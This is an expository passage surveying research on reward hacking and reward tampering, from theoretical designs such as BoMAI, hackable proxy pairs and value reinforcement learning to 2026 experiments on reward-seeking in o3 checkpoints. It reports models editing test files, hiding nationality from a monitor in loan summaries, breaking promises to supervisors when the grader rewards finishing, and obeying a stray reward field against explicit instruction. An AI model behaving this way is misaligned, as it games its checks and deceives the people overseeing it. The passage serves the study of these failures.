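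Another approach is to design the agent to maximise reward only within its current episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in its rewards. Nothing can leave the room until the operator opens the door, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time the agent could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximise, so power outside the room is of no use to it.

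This removes the incentive to build a fortress, but the agent could still gain by misleading the operator during the episode, for example with a persuasive but false argument. The design also requires an impractical amount of computing, because the agent has to simulate many versions of the whole world. Its safety depends on the room staying sealed. Many developers will want agents that pursue long projects in the world, and those agents would need a different safeguard.

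All these arguments concern agents that plan for reward, which training may or may not produce. Redwood's proposal would provide some evidence on whether it does. A pure reward-seeker that was already getting almost the maximum would still work as hard as it could for the small bonus. If a real AI worked less hard instead, that would suggest it did not pursue reward relentlessly and so was less likely to seize control to get more.

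Asking an AI what it wants is less informative. Redwood describes a small trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a guaranteed charity donation and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one sample, it chose the donation and denied having hidden preferences for such things. This denial is hard to interpret because the model had just read a draft of the proposal, which describes such preferences as unintended.

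## Can an objective be designed so that no trivial solution wins?

Designers can often write an objective whose best-scoring behaviour is the behaviour they want. It is much harder to write one where a higher score never comes with a worse result by the designers' standards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that in many settings the only useful proxy with this property ranks behaviours exactly as the designers would. Even a perfect scoring rule doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Other researchers have tried to design agents that gain nothing by tampering, but each design relies on assumptions and leaves some other way to cheat.

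### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected total of the proxy and lowers that of the true reward. If J stands for expected total reward, the pair is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because a set of rooms that earns more points is never worth less to the owner. If only the attic earns a point, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen,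 even though the owner would prefer the latter.

Ignoring small differences in value can cause the same problem. One point per room is a safe proxy if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

### Three chess policies

These proxies are safe only if the robot never chooses at random. For example, suppose a chess tournament awards 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. The designers of a chess program care about points, but their proxy counts only wins. Policy A always wins, policy B always draws and policy C always loses.

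| Policy | True reward per game | Proxy per game |
|---|---|---|
| A: always wins | 1 | 1 |
| B: always draws | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: always loses | 0 | 0 |
| A in 30% of games, C in the rest | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the program can use only A, B or C, the pair is unhackable. The proxy gives a draw and a loss the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the program can also choose at random between A and C, the pair becomes hackable. Switching from B to the mixture in the last row raises the proxy from 0 to 0.3 and lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.3. Allowing mixtures of B and C instead would keep the pair unhackable, because those mixtures never win and their proxy stays at 0.

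A more accurate proxy would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the proxy gave 0.49 for a draw, a program that won 49.5 percent of its games and lost the rest would beat B on the proxy (0.495 to 0.49) but earn fewer points (0.495 to 0.5). The pair is unhackable only if the proxy gives exactly 0.5 for a draw.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is true in general for environments with finitely many situations and actions. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. The second case doesn't help designers, because a constant reward such as "Return 1" is unhackable in this sense but gives an agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

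The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear. To calculate it, take the average number of times a policy chooses each action a in each situation s, with later steps counting for less if the designers discount them. Multiply each of these counts, F(s, a), by the reward for that action, R(s, a), and add up the results:

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its counts. Each reward function then has one uphill direction, the same everywhere. If the proxy and the true reward have different uphill directions, some steps raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Stochastic policies can take such a step because they can change by any small amount, for example by choosing one action slightly more often. The step is impossible only if both rewards have the same uphill direction or one of them is flat.

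The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction. But the harm within such a set can be tiny. Suppose the proxy is a chess program's win rate. A program that wins 99 percent of its games and draws the rest averages 0.995 points per game. If it instead wins 99.2 percent and loses the rest, the proxy rises by 0.002 and the average falls by 0.003 points.

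The result changes when the number of policies is finite, as it is if the agent never randomises. As long as the policies don't all behave identically, every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually until two policies it ranked differently tie, just before their order would reverse. In the chess example, this means lowering the value of a draw from 0.5 to 0, where draws and losses tie. At any lower value, the proxy would rank losing above drawing.

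There may be little room for such simplification, though. Skalse and colleagues studied a tiny environment with two situations and two actions, which allows four non-random policies. A reward function could assign equal value to two of these policies, but any that assigned equal value to three assigned it to all four.

### A hack that exists may never be found

The theorem shows that hacks exist, but this isn't evidence that an AI trained on the proxy will find one. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition compares every pair of policies, including those that training would never reach. For example, an AI that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low dishwashing score and a very high true reward. This is enough to make the proxy and the true reward hackable under the definition, but it doesn't suggest that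 an AI trained to wash dishes would hack its proxy.

The theorem also doesn't show that a trivial solution gets the highest score. If the chess program can always win, the policy that maximises its wins also maximises its points, even though the pair is hackable. The proxy is more dangerous when the program can't reliably beat its opponent, because gambling may then score higher on the proxy than taking a safe draw. Whether maximising the proxy gives a good result therefore depends on the task as well as the rule.

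Experiments also suggest that a hack's existence is a poor guide to how often systems use it. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who built proxies for nine settings and found that optimising the proxies led to reward hacking in five of them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an evidence review, describes language models that had trained on increasingly gameable tasks. In new tasks, they rewrote their own reward function less than 1 percent of the time.

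Several researchers have looked for a more practical standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too restrictive, and that a definition of reward hacking should apply only to reasonable proxies and set a threshold below which the true reward is too low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but compares only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that the true reward and the repaired proxy are unhackable over those two policies. This guarantee is much weaker, but it addresses the practical question of whether switching to the optimised policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

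Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. They also suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation. These are all ways of working with an imperfect proxy.

### Scoring a model of the world

Even with a perfect rule for assigning reward, an agent that valued the reward signal itself would still have a reason to use a delusion box. In 2012, Hibbard proposed removing this reason by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then scores the state of the world that the model describes. Hibbard compares this to judging his dogs' happiness when he can't see them, based on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

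In one of his examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it can be certain of three predictions in every four and has to guess the other, so its average score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

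The agent also has a delusion box that can make its sensor show any value. It leaves the box off, because with the box on it would lose track of the real variable and be right only half the time, for an average of 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would turn the box on, because it scores predictions of what its sensor will show.

Hibbard's approach assumes that the designers can describe what they care about in a way that matches something in the model the agent learns. He gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must develop some concept of John Smith and his health, and the description must pick out that concept and not a similar one. He admits that this won't work in an arbitrary environment, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. He supports the approach with two small examples, not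 a general proof.

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may also change how it represents its beliefs. Suppose it records 90 percent confidence that a light is on, and 10 percent that it is off, as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. They conclude that scoring the agent's beliefs solves the problem of faked observations only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent could get a high score by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, whose internal states are hard to interpret.

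The agent's reason for keeping its sensors clear also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned a perfect model would neither lose nor gain anything by blinding itself.

### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's agents need someone to write their utility function, which is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy. Giving rewards is easier, so in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. Such an agent playing chess would use its rewards to work out which positions its designers value, then aim for those positions.

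Treating reward as evidence of what the designers value doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent can either reach a neutral position, which it knows is worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designers value a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that they value it at +1. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Because it would expect that reward for a loss only if its designers valued losing at +1, it would become certain that they do and expect a utility of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, an agent like this always makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

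Their constraint compares two predictions. One is the reward the agent expects to see after an action, and the other is the reward implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take the action only if the two agree. In the example, its beliefs imply a one-third chance of seeing a reward of 1 after a loss. With a rigged sensor it would expect to see 1 for certain, so the constraint forbids rigging the sensor. The agent must then value a loss using its present beliefs:

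(2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3.

This is worse than the neutral position, so the agent doesn't lose on purpose. It can still learn from the rewards it sees, but it can't plan to make the evidence favor a convenient conclusion. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you whether there is any milk, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like putting a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

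With the constraint, designers don't have to list every way of tampering. In a toy experiment with 20 states and four possible sensor conditions, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor that reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings every permitted action left the sensor accurate.

The method assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are working properly. To ensure this, Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the agent's beliefs in a few situations where its sensors are known to be accurate. Two situations were enough in the toy experiment, which had only ten candidate utility functions. How to do this for a rich set of goals is an open question. Their theorem also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

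Some tampering can pass the test. For example, if every candidate utility function gives a position 0, a sensor stuck at 0 would give exactly the reading that the agent's beliefs imply. The agent has no incentive to jam its sensor like this, but it could do so by accident. It is more worrying if one of the candidates assigns value to the sensor's reading itself. That candidate would fit every reward the agent saw, whether or not the sensor was accurate, so evidence could never rule it out. The designers would have to exclude it or give it very little initial weight. A utility function about the world therefore isn't automatically safe, because the sensor is part of the world.

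### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent could also change the program that turns observations into reward, without tampering with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. One switch sets the reward for each rock in the goal area to +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip a switch by standing on it. At first the switches wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds, but visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary reward maximiser gets the most reward by setting both switches to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

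The remedy, credited to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the current function gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent flips the diamond switch, which makes diamonds worth 1 as well, and collects everything, the altered function will give it 3 at each later step. But under the current function that outcome is worth 2 − 1 = 1, while collecting only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to flip the switch.

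What the agent does about the user depends on whether it anticipates changes to its reward function:

| Agent | Response to the switches and user | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both switches to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and anticipates changes | Avoids both the switches and the user | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | Leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

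The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function is the realistic agent from the discussion of goal rewriting, so it protects even a mistaken reward function. The agent that ignores changes resembles the ignorant agent and has no incentive to avoid correction. When the user corrects the switches, it starts to pursue diamonds. But it also won't guard its reward function against accidents, and it can waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area that it later has to push out.

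Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function if two assumptions hold. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the score it gives a state of the world must not depend on what the reward function will be. The first assumption can fail if other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then alter it to persuade them to cooperate. For an agent that anticipates changes, they also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

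Even under these assumptions, the agent may feed false observations to an intact reward function. In another version of the grid world, the agent can see only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Preventing this requires a different safeguard, such as Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that the two approaches can be combined so that, under their assumptions, the agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. They acknowledge that designers would still have to specify a good reward function.

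Another proposal is an agent that plans for corrections without trying to influence them. One version tries to learn what the user really wants, and in the grid world it would visit the user as soon as possible. But an agent eager for information might interrogate the user by force. Another version predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, then pursues it. This version could ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

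### Ending the episode before tampering pays

Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the sealed-room agent described earlier, to maximize only the reward from its current episode. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the agent's actions so that it can learn from them, and the mentor steps in less often as the agent has less to learn. They prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

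Sealing the room works only if the agent also believes that outside events can't change its reward. As with the magic display and the camera, the agent's past rewards fit two theories. Its reward might be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later tampered with the stored number.

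The proposed solution is to make the agent favour theories that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs five more units starts with a hundred-thousandth of the weight. A theory in which the agent's reward depends on its effects outside the room should need more memory, because simulating it requires tracking the outside world as well as the room. With a small enough β, the agent will very probably eventually use only theories that give it no reason to seek outside power.

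This proof assumes that every dangerous theory that predicts accurately needs more memory than the truth. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but provides little evidence about an agent that can model the world. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still gives only informal arguments about how the agent would behave before then.

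The memory cell problem is also relevant to the other designs. Everitt and colleagues base their conclusions on diagrams of what can influence what. An agent acts on its own beliefs about those influences, so a correct diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

Even a perfectly sealed BoMAI could mislead the operator, but Cohen and colleagues think developers could safely fix this by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its previous answer. The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it got a high reward, but they doubt the threat would be credible, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

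### Tests on language models

Little evidence shows how these designs would work in language models. One likely obstacle is that a language model has no separate utility function or readable model of the world for designers to modify. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of similar grid worlds, but they studied reward hacking and standard training fixes, not agents designed to have no incentive to tamper. In a tomato-watering task where agents could exploit what they observed, GPT-5-mini had an average reward of 13.3 but a true score of 3.4. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the rewards in several of the grid worlds, the gap between reward and true performance grew.

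These gaps aren't all due to cheating, because the prompts didn't tell the models what the task was. In a boat-racing task, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's true score rose from −9 to 22 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. It still did much worse than a related reasoning model, which scored 48 without any instructions.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of an incentive-removing design. Like BoMAI, its method limits how far ahead reward matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. MONA instead rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of what happens later.

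In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, even if they weren't thorough, and for each test its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Another training method, MONA, gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success, so the model had no incentive to make the tests easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward than the ordinarily trained one, but its programs did better on thorough tests that it hadn't written. The training was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told both models to start out as bad programmers to leave room for improvement.

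In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the model didn't learn to signal nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

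MONA relies on the overseer's approval being independent of outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step. For example, the model in the programming experiment could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

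MONA may also prevent an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They recommend better monitoring rather than MONA for today's systems, but they expect monitoring to become insufficient as AI becomes more capable.

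## Does training produce systems that aim at reward?

Removing an agent's incentive to tamper helps only if the agent would respond to that incentive. The planners discussed so far respond to it because theorists defined them as maximising reward. What a neural network pursues depends instead on how training changes it. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a network with reward would not usually make reward its main goal. If he is right, a network might not pursue a trivial optimum even when it could reach it. In 2026, however, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that one model's behaviour came to depend increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded.

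### How reward changes a network

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, a family of learning rules that developers use to train language models. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the network act, records the reward R, and changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, ∇ gives the direction to change the parameters to make that choice more likely, and α sets the step size. Reward appears only as a multiplier. A large reward makes the network more likely to repeat what it just did, but the network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it internally.

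In one of Turner's examples, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so each press strengthens the computations that lead it to put rubbish in the bin. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to start pressing it. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but everything training has strengthened so far concerns rubbish. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since it can predict that pressing it would eventually make it stop tidying up. Omohundro's chess machine leaves its win counter alone for the same reason.

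Some theorems seem to contradict this by proving that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real system could do, and that a person whose brain met their conditions would inevitably end up crossing the world to take cocaine if it was rewarding enough.

This gives less protection the more easily a network could tamper by accident. If it would tamper in one training episode in a million, the chance that it ever does so in 10,000 episodes is about 1 percent, so training will probably have no tampering to strengthen. Over a million episodes the chance is about 63 percent, and one success makes the next more likely. Turner advised keeping the button away from the AI until the AI could predict what pressing it would do.

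Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He expected capable systems to care about reward a little, as many people care about pleasure, but not as their main motive. His argument is also compatible with specification gaming. The CoastRunners boat learned to circle the lagoon because circling earned points, and it could do that without a concept of points.

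### Three replies

The most direct reply is that some systems do search for reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward signal, but doubts that AIXI is a good guide to trained networks. His critics answer that a highly capable AI will have to plan, and that a planner might well score its plans by predicted reward. They also disagree about human behaviour. Turner thinks people rarely wirehead because reward has taught them to care about other things, such as their dogs, and they can see that wireheading would make them neglect those things. One critic, who has studied the brain's reward system, thinks people do aim at reward but are bad at predicting it. On this view, people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they vividly imagine the family they would abandon, and a better planner would be more likely to accept.

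The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that even a simple learning rule can produce a network that pursues reward. If a gambling machine has two arms and the left one pays out much more often, a network with no memory learns to pull the left arm. If someone then swaps the arms, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behavior. A different result follows if the network has a memory, sees its past rewards, and is trained with the arms swapped from time to time. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switches to the other, without any change to its parameters.

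The second network behaves as if it were working out which arm is better. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent. Each failure on the arm that had been good is then four times as likely if the arms have been swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. So REINFORCE, which does no planning, can produce a network that does something close to planning, aimed at reward.

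Gwern's example shows that a network trained with a simple learning rule doesn't necessarily ignore reward. It is weaker evidence that language models will pursue reward, because the network in the example sees its reward after every pull and needs it to choose well. A language model doesn't usually see the reward for its answer, so to aim at reward it would have to work out from the task what the grader was likely to reward.

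Another reply is that people who design learning algorithms try many methods and keep those that earn the most reward on a wide range of tasks. This search could lead them to methods that produce reward-maximisers, even if nobody intends it. One LessWrong writer guessed that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would train a maze-solving agent that looked more like a reward-maximiser than the agents in earlier maze experiments. Turner had considered this kind of pressure and thought it was probably too weak. Neither had measurements to support their view.

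### Turner's response in 2025

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" had covered two behaviours since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers to the unit tests into a program. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, for instance by setting the reward to the largest number the computer can store. Nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming, while his essay had been about pursuing reward. Writing on the forums as TurnTrout, he had already agreed that these models optimise for something, such as passing the tests, but not for reward in his sense.

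As evidence on tampering, he cited Anthropic's experiment with increasingly gameable tasks. By his count, the Claude model edited its reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials, or roughly 0.02 percent.

The line between the two behaviours isn't always clear. One commenter mentioned a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Another replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it. Everitt and colleagues would still count overwriting the timer as reward tampering, because it corrupts the information that determines the reward. A model can therefore tamper without being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, if it aims only to make the task look finished.

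Turner also withdrew an argument he made in 2022, which assumed that a network would acquire other goals before it learned about reward, just as children love their friends before they learn about dopamine. But language models are pretrained on text that describes reinforcement learning before they undergo it. Reasoning about what will earn reward can therefore appear early in reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen it. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, and has published criteria for judging whether he is right.

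He acknowledged that nobody had a reliable way to test why a model chose an action. A model that aims to help and one that aims for a high score may write the same program. Even when the word "reward" appears in a model's reasoning, it may loosely mean success.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

A test of whether a model aims at reward has to separate what the model does from what its behaviour depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking is a particular way of getting a high score. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model might skip every difficult unit test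 out of habit, without considering how anyone will score its work. A reward-seeking model with a good grader might never cheat, because honest work would score best.

Reward-seeking is therefore invisible as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To detect it, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something else, then see whether the model does what the grader rewards or what the developers want.

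The obvious way to test whether a model aims at reward is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.5, the model tended to follow the stated grader over the two alternatives, by 19 and 40 points. After they added a one-line prefix prompting it to think about the purpose of the task, it slightly favoured the alternatives, by 9 and 5 points.

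### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs before the test. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. Half the documents were about a grader and half were about the users. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

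The users' preference must conflict with the grader's because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and write comprehensions to help them. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. When users want the opposite, helping them cannot explain a shift towards the grader's choice.

Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often they used comprehensions:

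gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the rival prefers them.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and its users would have a gap near zero. For most comparisons, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds instead of raw percentages, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further in that direction. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 50 to 59 percent multiplies them by about 1.4.

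They repeated the procedure with two other style choices, whether to use single or double quotation marks and how to handle errors. They also used two more rivals, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The law served as a control, since a model has little reason to think about it while programming.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new role least well. That is plausible, but it means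 changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

### The trend in o3

The main experiment used four snapshots, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of programming task.

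Averaged over all tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the three rival authorities grew between the first and last checkpoints. The estimated probability that it had grown was above 99.9 percent in each case. The gaps between the rival authorities changed much less, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The trend was strong on short Python tasks, but on programming tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 17 percent. The researchers trained just one copy per setting. However, when they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates varied only between 82 and 86 percent.

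The late checkpoint might also just have been better at recalling the documents. On the ten tasks with an alignment theme, it mentioned the documents' contents in about 11 percent of the fifth of samples with the longest reasoning, compared with about 1 percent for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's advantage over each rival still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7 percent in each case. But this check used very little data, since it kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's samples on any of those ten tasks.

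The models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never anyone else's. In one example, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. This counts as reward-seeking under the definition, because the model acted on its belief about the grader. But it doesn't show that the model decided to defy the leadership, whose wishes it may not have considered.

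### Promises that depend on the grader

In the next test, which had higher stakes than the one involving quotation marks, a model has to finish a programming task that requires a certain editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

This time, one set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

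| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. It seems to have already been acting as though finishing was what counted. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the opposite belief, which made it keep its promise more often. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

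These results are hard to explain if the late checkpoint aimed only to finish its tasks or pass the tests, as Turner had suggested of earlier models. A model with that aim should have broken its promise under both beliefs about the grader. Instead, the checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

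In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a clear example, the late checkpoint did weigh the two sides. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's unit tests, so it made the promise and broke it. In a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, beliefs about the grader again made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

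### A model trained to hack

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark's team compared each model with its original version on short Python tasks, measuring how much its use of comprehensions depended on the grader.

| Model | Average gap before training to hack | Average gap after |
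|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why the models started choosing the grader's preferred style, because the invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning to hack seems to have made the models more attentive to graders in general. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference between the two rows. The small effect on Kimi suggests that a model can learn to hack without becoming much of a reward-seeker.

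Hacking can't be the whole explanation for o3, though. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the part of its training that researchers examined. Over the same period, the model reasoned more and more about rewards, grading and oversight, even in some tasks where its reasoning didn't get longer. It also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. Ordinary training may encourage this, because guessing what a grader will reward helps with almost any task.

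### A stray reward field

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on checkpoints from the same training run. The user asks for an even number, but the prompt also contains what looks like leftover data indicating that an odd number will earn the reward. The model can follow either the user's request or the data.

The late checkpoint followed the field more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3, however the researchers worded the instructions. It ignored the field when its name suggested something bad, such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't obeying just any hint. During training, the model became more likely to follow fields named "score" or "grade". When the researchers wrote the hint in an esoteric programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and gave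 the number that the hint rewarded.

Confusion about what the user wanted can't fully explain this behavior. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the field even after the researchers told it, more and more emphatically, that they didn't want it to and that doing so would be misaligned.

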